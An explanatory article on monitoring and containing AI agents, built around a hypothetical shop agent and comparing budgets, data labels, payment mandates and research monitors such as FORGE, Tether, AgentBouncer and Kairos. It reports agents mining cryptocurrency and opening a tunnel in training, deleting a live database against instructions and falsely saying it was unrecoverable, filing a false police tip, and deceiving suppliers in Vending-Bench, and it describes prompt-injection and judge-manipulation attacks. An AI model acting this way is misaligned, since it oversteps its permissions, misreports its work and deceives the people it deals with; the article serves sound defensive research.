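The monitor also has to detect the agent's promises. This is easy with the order tool, which has a field for the price, but harder with an email such as "We'll take 500 boxes at 4 dollars each". That email could commit the shop to paying 2,000 dollars, although sending it moves no money or stock. A classifier could look for such sentences, but it would miss some. The owner can reduce the risk by telling suppliers that only numbered purchase orders bind the shop, and by letting only the order tool issue them. Whether that notice would protect the shop from a supplier who relied on the email depends on local law.

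### Compute put to another use

A compute budget limits how much compute an agent uses but not what the agent uses it for. *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba team's paper on an agent model called ROME, describes an example from the model's training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

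The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. When the alerts continued, they compared the alert times with their training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. Without being instructed to in any task, the agent had diverted some of the processors (GPUs) provided for training to cryptocurrency mining. It had also opened a tunnel to an outside computer, again without instruction, which could have let someone bypass the firewall.

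Suppose a team assigns 100 GPUs to training for a day, or 2,400 GPU-hours, and the agent diverts five of them to mining. Training uses 2,280 GPU-hours and mining uses 120, so the total matches the allotment. *Let It Flow* reports that the mining raised costs but does not give an amount, so it is unclear whether a spending limit would have helped.

Labels would not have helped much either, since mining traffic need not contain secrets and the team found no prompt that had asked for it. A permission that lets the training servers connect only to a short list of addresses would work better, because the firewall could then block the mining traffic and the tunnel without anyone having to judge their purpose. The team could also compare compute with results. If 2,400 GPU-hours normally complete 1,000 training steps but today completed only 950, someone should find out what the other 5% of the GPU-hours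 were used for.

### Deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but a restore worked.

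A budget would have allowed the deletion, because it used almost no resources. A secrecy rule would have allowed it because no data left the system, and a trusted-source rule would have allowed it because no outsider had prompted the agent.

Data fail the test for totals because people can copy them. Copying makes secrets hard to protect, but it limits the harm from deletion, since a record is lost only if no other copy exists. The damage from a deletion therefore depends more on backups than on how many records the agent deletes.

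Some checks on totals pass because records were deleted. An empty ledger balances, since its entries sum to zero, and an empty stock table satisfies 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check vacuous if it passes whenever the thing it tests is missing. They found 47 such checks in agent software that had already shipped and passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations from sources it already had on its list, so an invented case from an unlisted source passed. A check on the shop's ledger should therefore begin by confirming that yesterday's entries are still there.

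Lemkin's instructions were only text in the agent's conversation, and the model could fail to follow them. The database itself enforces permissions, so if the agent's account lacks permission to delete live records, the deletion fails whatever the model decides. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the incident by announcing an automatic separation between test and live databases. In the shop, the agent could have permission to add ledger entries but not to remove them. It would correct a mistake as accountants do, with a second entry that reverses the first.

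Backups limit the damage from deletions that permissions allow. If the shop copies its database every hour to a place where the agent cannot write, a deletion loses at most about an hour of records. But restoring a copy works only for systems the owner controls, so it cannot recall an email. Zhu and Wang point out that for irreversible payments, messages and disclosures, making amends afterwards is weaker than prevention.

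### False statements

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. They found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

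Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

Submitting a form spends nothing, and an invented tip reveals no secret. A trusted-source rule might have blocked the form because the model had just read an outside web page, but it would also have blocked every harmless form in the exercise. It would still allow the same false tip from an agent that had read only trusted text. Restricting permissions fits this case better, since an agent that can read websites but not submit forms could not have sent the tip.

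Lying can even make the totals look better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes tests in which each model received 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine and had one simulated year to make as much money as possible. All three deceived their suppliers:

- Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms that it had agreed with suppliers.
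- GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had not paid for.
- Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and made this a written policy.

GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428 over six runs, the second-highest result of any model. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 won an earlier competition after signing price-fixing agreements with its rivals and secretly undercutting them.

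If a shop records deliveries as they arrive, its ledger will show unpaid goods as money owed and a duplicate shipment as extra stock. It won't reveal that an agent lied about past prices. Suppose the agent emails a supplier an invented price history, which persuades the supplier to charge 3 dollars a box instead of 4. The shop pays 60 dollars for 20 boxes, and every entry in its ledger is accurate. The email also passes the label checks, because the supplier is allowed to read it and it contains no secrets.

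Customers could be deceived in the same way, but the evidence from simulations is hard to interpret. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson of Andon Labs described how Anthropic's model Fable considered refusing to refund the buyer of a faulty product, reasoning that a simulated person could not be harmed. The same model might treat a real customer better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* adds that the simulation includes adversarial suppliers, so the agents were not always dealing with honest businesses.

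The owner can prevent some false statements by having a program fill in the facts. If an email to a supplier mentions the last price paid, the program can copy it from the ledger into a fixed sentence. For free text, someone has to review the draft, and the review helps only if that person can check the draft's claims. The owner could compare a price history with the ledger in a minute, but might not be able to tell whether a supplier's competitor had offered a discount.

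### What a payment mandate fixes

Payment mandates build some of these rules into the payment itself. A mandate is a signed record of what an agent may buy or pay. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), one mandate goes to the seller and a linked one to the companies that handle the payment.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use mandates. The owner can approve one finished purchase on a screen that no language model controls, or approve a set of limits in advance and have the agent sign each purchase with its own key. Either way, fixed code must check the mandates. But the agent drafts their contents, so the owner must look for a wrong payee or an excessive amount before signing.

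The seller signs the contents of the basket, and both mandates include a hash of the signed version. If the price or the items change after approval, the hash no longer matches. AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Checkout Mandate* define these fields and limits:

| | One approved purchase | Limits approved in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Identifier, name and optional website | List of allowed payees |
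| Amount | Exact amount and currency | Range for each payment, and a total budget for repeated payments |
| Means of payment | One card or other instrument | List of allowed instruments |
| Goods | Hash of the signed basket | Allowed sellers, acceptable items and exact quantities |
| Timing | Optional payment date | Range of dates, frequency and maximum number of payments |
| Returns and other terms | Whatever the signed basket contains | No limit defined |
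| Payee's bank account | No field | No field |

If the shop's owner approves 20 boxes of bags in advance, orders for 30 or 10 boxes fail. A "no returns" order for 20 passes unless somebody defines an additional limit, which the protocol allows.

The list of payees would stop the agent from paying a seller the owner had not approved. But a payee in AP2 is an identifier and a name, which another system has to match to an account. If an attacker changes the account details in that system, the mandate is still valid and the money goes to the attacker.

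The budget works like the shop's spending limit, so someone has to keep a running total. Farigate, which offers software for checking AP2 mandates, records the budget but does not yet enforce it. If nobody else kept the total, ten payments of $80 would each stay under a limit of $100 per payment but together exceed a $500 budget by $300.

The specification is also unclear about units. Payment amounts are whole numbers of cents, so 19900 means 199 dollars. The limit on each payment should be in cents too, but the specification's example is 100.50. The budget is defined only as a number, with 1000.00 as an example. If one program writes a 500-dollar budget as 50000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the second program will apply a budget a hundred times too high.

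Someone also has to stop the agent from using one approval for two purchases. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* assigns this job to the agent's side and suggests that fixed code check each purchase before signing it with the agent's key. If the model could use the key directly, it could sign both purchases without that check.

There is little experience of how well this works in practice. Lumar (2026) reported that AP2's developers donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in April 2026, but that no outside company had a verified production deployment as of 28 July.

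### What mandates leave to disputes

If a purchase goes wrong, the mandates and receipts provide evidence of what the owner approved and what each company saw. AP2 does not specify how to resolve a dispute or how long companies must keep the evidence. The receipts record whether the order and the payment succeeded, but they have no field for whether the goods arrived, so the shop would need its own delivery records to show that a supplier had sent 18 boxes instead of 20.

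The records can also fail to connect a purchase to what the user asked for. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The retailer may have relied on a general permission the user granted weeks earlier.

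Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and that the user approve these limits before the agent starts. A bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026 would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across the companies involved.

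AP2 would prevent the purchase if the retailer required a mandate and the user had signed none. But a mandate left over from an earlier shopping task might still cover the shirt. AP2 therefore recommends that mandates approved in advance expire as soon as the task allows, and that the agent's software let users manage active ones.

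## Does the monitor see and stop every action?

A budget, a label or a payment mandate restricts only the actions that reach the monitor. If the shop's agent could pay a supplier by a route the monitor doesn't cover, the weekly limit would not apply to that payment. The monitor also has to stop a payment before the money leaves, because detecting the payment afterwards does not bring the money back.

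### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972, Anderson set three requirements for a reference monitor, all of which are harder to meet with AI agents: it must check every attempt to access a protected resource, the programs it controls must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to test completely.

Many agents can write and run scripts, whose file changes and network requests never appear as tool calls. A monitor that checks only calls to the shop agent's five tools would miss these actions if the agent could also run scripts. Checking every action also requires knowing what the agent is connected to. That requirement was not met in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which a misconfiguration left models connected to real systems.

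Protection from tampering has to cover the monitor's rules and records as well as its code. The shop's agent must not be able to raise its own budget, edit the stored supplier accounts or remove a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a possible attacker of the monitor. The monitor must therefore handle even hostile requests safely.

Complete testing was a realistic aim for a mechanism that looked up each request in a list of permissions. A monitor for agents needs rules that depend on earlier events, and it relies on other software to report what the agent did. Developers can prove a small set of rules correct, but the guarantee still depends on those reports.

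### What a monitor sees from each position

A monitor can check tool calls, system calls, network traffic, or requests at the service that carries them out. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to another computer.

| Position | What the monitor sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | The tool and its arguments, such as a payment of 80 dollars to a named supplier | What a script does once it is running |
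| System calls | The files a program opens and the connections it makes | Whether the bytes in a file are an invoice |
| Network exit | The destination, and the contents if the monitor can decrypt them | Changes to local files |
| Payment service | The payee and amount of every payment, whatever route the request took | The email or instruction behind the payment |

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, give an example of what a tool monitor misses. They offered a programming agent a tool described as checking whether a code change was well formed. It did, but it also deleted a system file containing password data. The tool's description and output looked normal, so a monitor that read only those could not detect the deletion, although it was visible as a system call.

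The tradeoff is that system calls reveal less about what an action means. If the shop's agent saves an invoice, a monitor at this level sees a program write some bytes to a file. It cannot identify them as an invoice or check whether the account number is right. Encrypted network traffic reveals even less, usually just an address and a port number, so Joos and Pradel added a proxy that decrypts web requests and shows the monitor their full address and contents.

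If the service enforces the rules, the monitor doesn't need to watch everything the agent does. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker that holds the only credentials for changing a company's cloud systems. The agent submits a signed approval with each request. The broker checks that the request matches the approval, that the approval hasn't been used or revoked, and that circumstances haven't changed since it was granted. If these checks pass, the broker creates a short-lived credential for that one action.

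In the shop, a script could still contact the payment service directly, but the service would reject the payment request because the script has no credentials. This works only if the service rejects requests from everyone except the broker. If the agent's software still has an old password that works, it can bypass the broker's checks.

A monitor can also combine several positions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows this if the parts together check every relevant action before it runs.

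### Rules about the history of a tool call

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, introduce, works mainly at the tool interface. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, and links each event to the later events it may have influenced. Developers write rules about this graph in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule is:

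block action *a* if *a* sends data outside, *a* depends on untrusted input, and *a* depends on a secret.

Dependence carries over from one event to the next, so the rule still applies even if the secret has passed through five messages or two other agents. FORGE treats each message from a model as dependent on everything in that model's conversation.

Rules can also require one action to come before another. In one test, agents were told to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it, and they reached the right answer in every trial. The shop could use the same kind of rule to block any payment that has no matching delivery receipt in the graph.

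When FORGE blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason, which can help the agent correct its mistake. On simulated airline customer service, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of the three models did slightly worse. The gains came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked at least one call.

Palumbo and colleagues also compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo. Under the first, which followed FIDES, the decision about a call depended on everything in the agent's context. Under the second, it depended on whether the user had requested the action and where its important arguments came from. Attacks succeeded in less than 1% of runs with either set, but agents completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks with the first and 62.5% with the second.

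FORGE guarantees that an action the rules forbid will not run, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the graph describes events faithfully. The developers have to meet both conditions by connecting FORGE to every part of the agent's software that can act.

### Following a command into the operating system

Like Flowsh, *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in isolation and checks its file changes and network requests before they take effect. It translates the command's system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload, then checks these against the rules and updates the labels on files. Suppose the shop's agent uploads a stock report to a supplier's website, copies the customer list into the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy has made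 the report confidential.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the rules in the proof assistant Lean and proved seven properties of them, including that secret data never reaches an outside computer. The proofs cover runs of any length, but they start from the translated actions, and nobody has proved that the translation from system calls is correct. The researchers tested it with randomly generated workflows and with an agent instructed to defeat the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after they had fixed the errors they found.

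The translation relies on guesses about meaning. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them. A search through every file on the computer therefore counts as reading the secret ones, and such searches caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

Tether blocked all 344 attacks in the main test, but that test included only recorded runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. They also refined the rules by testing drafts on benchmark runs, so new rules might do worse on new tasks.

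Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer decides whether to allow each system call before the operating system carries it out. A fixed list allows routine calls, a cache reuses earlier decisions, and a language model judges the rest by how necessary and how safe they seem for the task. Programming tasks led to about 28,000 decisions each on average, of which the model made eight.

Blocking one call lets the rest of the command continue. When the tool tried to delete the password file, AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and the agent still finished its task. An older system, AgentSentinel, examined events after they happened and then stopped the program responsible. In 24 of the 340 attacks, it stopped the program only after all the harm was done.

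AgentBouncer's model saw which file a program was trying to change but not the new text, so it could not reliably judge some changes. Most successful attacks consisted of steps that did not look harmful on their own, such as reading a configuration file.

### Holding an action until more is known

A harmless action and the start of an attack can look identical. Suppose the agent finds an online guide to the shop's stock software with instructions to install a script that runs before every stock update. Legitimate guides include such steps too, so a monitor that has to decide immediately must either block useful work or risk letting in a harmful script.

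Kairos, which Hempel, Loose and colleagues built (*KAIROS*, 2026), can postpone the decision. It puts the script in a temporary layer over the shop's files, where the agent keeps working. If the script then tries to send out the customer list, Kairos blocks the request and discards the script before it reaches the real files. If nothing suspicious happens, Kairos makes the changes permanent. This uses an edit automaton's ability to suppress a step and insert it later.

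How long Kairos can hold an action depends on what the agent needs back:

| Action | What Kairos can do |
|---|---|
| Change a file | Apply the change to the temporary layer |
| Send a request whose reply can wait | Hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetch information the agent needs now | Decide before sending |

The shop's monitor could hold an order confirmation until the end of the task, but not a request for a supplier's current price, because the agent needs the real answer to continue. Kairos also cannot make the agent forget a stand-in reply. If Kairos later refuses the request, it has to tell the agent that the action never happened.

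On AgentDojo, a strict version of Kairos that refused every doubtful action completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks. A version that held doubtful actions and had a language model decide on them completed 85.1%, and any increase in successful attacks was within the normal variation between runs.

Holding actions reduces task completion more when later steps depend on them. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, agents with Kairos completed 37.1%, compared with a published 55.5% for an unprotected agent. Tasks with one held action kept 90% of their success rate, and those with two or more kept 62%.

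The table compares the main results for the four systems:

| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the system | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1%, 0.9% | 83.7%, 62.5% | 1.8 seconds per run |
| Tether | Replays of recorded runs | 344 of 344, 0 of 344 | Not measured, but false alarms in 4.7% of ordinary runs | No figure, though tracing slowed the tests |
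| AgentBouncer | 85 programming tasks, 340 attacks | 99.4%, 10.6% | 71.5%, 72.9% | 47 seconds per task |
| Kairos | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% | About 2 milliseconds per file operation, plus the model's decisions |

These results can't be used to rank the systems, because the agents, tasks and attacks differ. AgentDojo's tools are also simulated, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that gave Kairos the name and arguments of each tool call. In real use, Kairos would see only file operations and network requests. Its AgentDojo results therefore don't show how much security or usefulness it would lose without the tool names and arguments.

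### Stop controls that do not stop everything

Many frameworks for building agents let the owner pause a run for approval, cancel it or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks. The tests used small programs without a language model so that any failure would come from the framework.

Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held the branch that was waiting for approval, but another action that had started in the same step still ran. Suppose the shop's agent simultaneously requests a 400-dollar order and an email telling the supplier to expect it. The order waits for the owner, but the email goes out, and the supplier has already read it when the owner rejects the order.

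| Control | What an owner might expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing happens until the owner decides | Parallel actions ran in all five frameworks with such a control |
| Resuming after approval | Completed actions do not run again | Actions ran twice in both versions of LangGraph, but not in three other frameworks |
| Cancellation | No action finishes afterwards | Some kinds of action still finished in all six |
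| Time limit | No action finishes after the deadline | Results varied, and one framework refused to set a limit it could not enforce |

Khan describes these as mismatches between the controls' names and their behavior, and leaves open whether each is a bug or a design choice. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did.

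The risk of harm depends on how often a model requests both actions together. In tests with live models on LangGraph, an action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time a model made the two requests in one step. However, Khan wrote the tasks to create opportunities for this. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the problem did not arise.

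Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every action must pass through. It holds other actions while an approval is pending, drops rejected ones and blocks repeats. The gate prevented every failure Khan had measured and added about a millisecond per change. It too works only if no action can bypass it.

### Language models as judges

AgentBouncer and Kairos both rely on a language model to decide cases that their fixed rules leave open. When Joos and Pradel removed the model and refused those cases, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2% of its tasks because the fixed list could not specify in advance which files each task would need to change.

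Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands before they run. Tether blocked all the attacks, while Auto Mode caught 91.6% of them and raised false alarms in 9.7% of ordinary runs. Giving Auto Mode Tether's rules in writing cut its false alarms to 3.5%, below Tether's 4.7%, but it then caught only 89.2% of attacks. On one of the two benchmarks, Auto Mode with the written rules caught 143 of 145 attacks and raised a third as many false alarms as Tether.

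Such a judge cannot meet Anderson's requirement of complete testing because researchers can only try it on samples, whereas Tether's proofs cover every sequence of actions its rules might face. A judge that misses 1% of attacks still has about a 5% chance of catching every attack in a test of 300. Sistla and colleagues also found that Auto Mode could give different verdicts on the same run.

An attacker may also be able to influence the judge, because the judge often has to read the text that made an action doubtful. AgentBouncer hides tool call results from its judge, but the judge still reads the user's task and the agent's explanation. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the other attacks. An attacker that repeatedly rewrote its text succeeded against Kairos in 8.8% of cases. These successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user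 had told the agent to follow a document.

Kairos limits what a mistaken judge can do. The judge decides only the cases that the fixed rules don't settle, it cannot override a refusal, and an unreadable answer from it counts as a refusal. Hempel and colleagues can therefore guarantee that no action takes effect outside until the monitor releases it, however the judge behaves, but they can only measure how often the monitor releases actions it should have stopped.

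In the shop, fixed rules could refuse any payment above the weekly limit or to an account the owner hasn't stored, leaving the judge to decide whether an email fits the owner's request. An attacker who persuaded the judge could get a bad email sent, but not a payment that broke those rules. Hempel and colleagues did not test rules that refuse actions outright, because they wanted to avoid tailoring rules to attacks they already knew. Their results therefore do not show how much such rules would help.

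## What does an agent gain from having both kinds of rule?

Limits on totals and rules about information catch different failures, so the shop's agent is safer with both. A spending cap can also make it safe to relax a label that would otherwise block useful work. But using both means that the owner has more rules to maintain and that an attacker can use up a budget to block honest purchases.

### One week at the shop

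On Monday, the owner asks the agent to order 15 boxes of paper bags for 60 dollars. The agent fails to find the confirmation and keeps ordering again. Later in the week, three other things go wrong:

| Day | What happens | Spending limit | Labels | Stock count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent tries to place a ninth 60-dollar order | Blocks it, because the total would be 540 dollars | Allow it | Not yet due |
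| Wednesday | An emailed invoice for 90 dollars gives new bank details | Allows it, because the total would be 150 dollars | Block it | Not yet due |
| Thursday | The agent attaches the customer list to an email to a courier | Allows it, because the email costs nothing | Block it | Not yet due |
| Saturday | The ledger includes ten boxes that never arrived | No objection | No objection | Reveals the gap |

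The labels allow Monday's orders because the request came from the owner and the price from the shop's records. The monitor reserves 60 dollars for each of the eight orders, or 480 dollars in total. On Tuesday, the supplier cancels seven of them and the monitor releases 420 dollars, so Wednesday's invoice fits within the limit. The owner phones that supplier and pays the account already on file.

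The courier isn't allowed to read the customer list, so the monitor blocks Thursday's email. On Friday, the clerk signs for 15 boxes of bags without counting them, although only five have arrived. The clerk is a trusted source and the order is within budget, so this breaks neither rule. With 40 boxes at the start of the week and 12 used, the ledger shows 40 + 15 − 12 = 43, but the shelves hold 33. The owner hasn't yet paid for the bags and can withhold 40 dollars for the ten missing boxes.

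The spending limit stopped the loop only after it had allowed eight orders, seven of them mistakes. A limit of one order per request would have stopped the loop at the second order.

### Relaxing a label under a cap

Labels can also block honest work. Suppose the owner asks for 20 boxes at this week's price, which the supplier sends by email. The order would depend on untrusted text, so a strict rule refuses it. The owner could mark the whole email as trusted, but then anything in it could affect the order. A narrower exception lets one number through and limits what that number can do:

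1. An isolated model reads the email and returns only a price per box.
2. The quantity comes from the owner's request, and the supplier's account comes from the shop's records.
3. The monitor refuses any price above 5 dollars and allows only one such order a week.

If q is the quantity, p the emailed price and p<sub>max</sub> the highest price allowed, then

payment = q × p ≤ q × p<sub>max</sub> = 20 × 5 = 100 dollars.

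The owner knows this limit before the email arrives. If the usual price is 4 dollars and the boxes arrive, the shop overpays by at most 20 dollars. If the supplier never delivers, the shop loses at most 100 dollars. Before the exception was added, the label guaranteed that no outsider could influence the order. Now an outsider can influence it, but can't use the exception to make the shop lose more than 100 dollars a week.

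The limit depends on all three steps. If the email could supply the account number, the money could go to a thief. If the monitor didn't limit the number of orders, repeated emails could use up all 500 dollars. If the acting model read the full email, hidden instructions could lead it to do something else.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested the first step. The model that acts receives information from untrusted text only as numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list. A shopping agent, for example, receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review instead of the review. No injected instruction succeeded against any of the three kinds of agent tested. The shopping and calendar agents completed about as many tasks as before, but a bug-fixing agent's success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0% because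 it needed the descriptions in the bug reports. The method does not stop false values, so the shop still needs the price cap.

*Trident* combines a stored payee with a cap on the amount. In its main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email and the user asks the agent to deal with the invoice. An administrator has already written a rule that permits one payment of up to $5,000 to an account from a stored vendor record. Before the agent reads the email, a separate model selects this rule. The model can lower the cap if the user named an amount, but cannot raise it.

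The monitor fills in the account number from the vendor's record. No trusted record gives the amount, so the monitor applies the cap to the amount in the email. The email can influence which of three known vendors gets the money and how much, but it cannot introduce a new account. The rule allows only one payment, so the agent cannot exceed the cap by paying repeatedly.

An attacker can still stop the shop from getting its bags. If the emailed price is 50 dollars, the monitor refuses the order, and if it is 10 cents, the supplier will reject it. This kind of exception also works only for harms that add up, so it cannot cover free text.

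*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends relaxing a label only when a policy authorises it, and having the monitor keep enforcing its rules afterwards.

### Labels and quotas in one monitor

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a monitor that tracks both where data came from and how often the agent has acted. In their main example, an agent must send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The monitor allows the email only if it meets four conditions:

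- The text has a public label.
- An approved tool that removes private fields produced the text.
- The address matches Alice's entry in a designated directory.
- The agent has not yet used its one permitted send.

With only the public label, the agent could send the text to the wrong person or send it ten times. In the shop, a quota of one bag order would have stopped Monday's loop after the first order.

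Agenra deducts from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore the amount if the tool fails. This stops retry loops, but if the mail service is down, Alice won't get the report unless somebody grants another send.

Quotas also make permissions harder to change safely. Suppose the agent may make one payment to the tape supplier and one to the bag supplier, and the monitor checks these permissions in that order. The owner then widens the tape permission to cover either supplier. If the agent pays for bags first, that payment uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover tape. The change therefore blocks a sequence of payments that was allowed before. It also lets the agent pay the bag supplier twice.

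Raising a quota, by contrast, never breaks a workflow that used to run, but it can be unsafe. If Alice's quota goes from one to two, every old workflow still runs, but the agent can also send the report twice. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check separately whether a change preserves honest work and whether it allows something forbidden. In a set of 51 changes, their preservation check approved all 21 that kept every workflow running and none of the 30 that broke one. Two of the approved changes widened a permission and allowed something forbidden, so a change that passes this check can still be unsafe. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the set themselves, so it doesn't show how well the check would handle changes that real businesses make.

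In tests with live agents, attacks caused 15 unauthorised sends of the report in 20 runs with an unprotected Qwen model and one in 20 with an unprotected Hermes model. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did a simpler guard hand-written for this task. Under attack, Qwen completed only 5 of 20 deliveries and Hermes 10, with or without a guard. Without an attack, both models completed every delivery. In GitHub tasks with newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those tests show no security benefit.

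The checks add little time. A workflow of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3 milliseconds, including the time to run the tools. Searching in advance for forbidden sequences is much slower. It took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for sequences of up to eight.

### A budget for access

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a budget that limits access instead of money. The agent starts with few permissions, leases more when a task requires them, and pays for every minute it holds them. If w<sub>g</sub> is the power of permission g, the cost per minute is

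s × Σ h<sub>g</sub> w<sub>g</sub>, summing over the leased permissions.

Read permission might have a power of 1, write permission 3 and admin permission 9. The factor h<sub>g</sub> rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. It is 1.5 when one of these is present and 3 when two are. The monitor refuses any request that would add the third, regardless of the budget.

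The session keeps these marks even after the agent gives up the access, so they work like coarse labels. They also cause label creep. For example, an agent that has read a stranger's email and the customer list cannot write to anyone outside for the rest of the session.

In the paper's example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. Both factors are always at least 1, so over an hour the agent's leased power, multiplied by the minutes it holds it, cannot exceed

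600 + 5 × 60 = 900.

That is enough for at most 15 read permissions held for the whole hour, unless the owner approves more.

The example then simulates an attack in which a planted instruction tells a programming agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private project a minute. It gets access to eight, but the remaining budget can't cover a ninth. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and all eight leases end. The monitor blocks both of the agent's attempts to publish the code, one of them after the leases have ended. The budget limits how much the agent can read and for how long, while the rule on combinations prevents the leak.

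Parkinson and colleagues chose the settings to illustrate the design and have not tested it with a real agent. They also note that the budget limits exposure but not harm, since a secret can leak within seconds.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) accounts for harm more directly. For each action, it deducts from a budget the loss expected to remain after any attempt to undo the action. All actions taken on the same party's behalf share one budget. In the shop, an order that the supplier will cancel for a 5-dollar fee would use 5 dollars of this budget, while an irreversible 60-dollar transfer would use 60. A trusted program sets the deductions, so the agent cannot understate them. In the paper's tests, this approach allowed more useful work than a flat cap at the same level of safety.

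### Draining a budget

A budget gives an attacker a way to block honest work. If emails trick the shop's agent into spending 500 dollars with approved suppliers, it will have nothing left for the bags it needs. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their design. With their example settings, an agent needs 120 units in its budget before it can lease the access to fix a piece of software. If an attack emptied the budget, the agent would have to wait at least 24 minutes before it could lease that access.

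Labels can limit this damage. The monitor could set a separate budget of 100 dollars for purchases that outsiders influenced and keep the other 400 for the owner's requests. An attacker could then block purchases based on emailed prices but not other purchases.

Attackers can also drain an agent's computing budget by planting very long text that it rereads at every step, or by returning errors that make it keep trying. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such attacks raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The paper's defence gives each part of a task its own token allowance, which retries and new plans do not renew. Before a part can start, a trusted program checks business records to confirm that the parts it depends on are finished. Interrupted work can draw on a shared recovery pool, which also never resets.

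With this design, an attacker who exhausts the allowance for reading mail cannot spend the allowance for placing orders. But an order that depends on the mail still has to wait, and Chen and colleagues do not guarantee that interrupted work will recover.

A single cap for a whole account does not provide this separation. Khan notes that Amazon's cloud service can automatically withdraw services when an account reaches its cap, so one agent that used up the cap could also stop the shop's other software.

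### When a layer fails

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for agents on shared scientific computers. The monitor combines limits on data volume with checks for sensitive files, hidden transfers between agents and known attack phrases. In a controlled test, the full monitor detected all four attacks. With any one mechanism removed, it missed only the attack that mechanism was designed to catch.

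The shop's week follows the same pattern, but four attacks matched to four mechanisms cannot show how often each mechanism would matter in practice. The monitor also reacts only after a violation. In tests on real hardware, the attacks sent out 50 to 519 bytes before the monitor detected them, enough for several customers' phone numbers.

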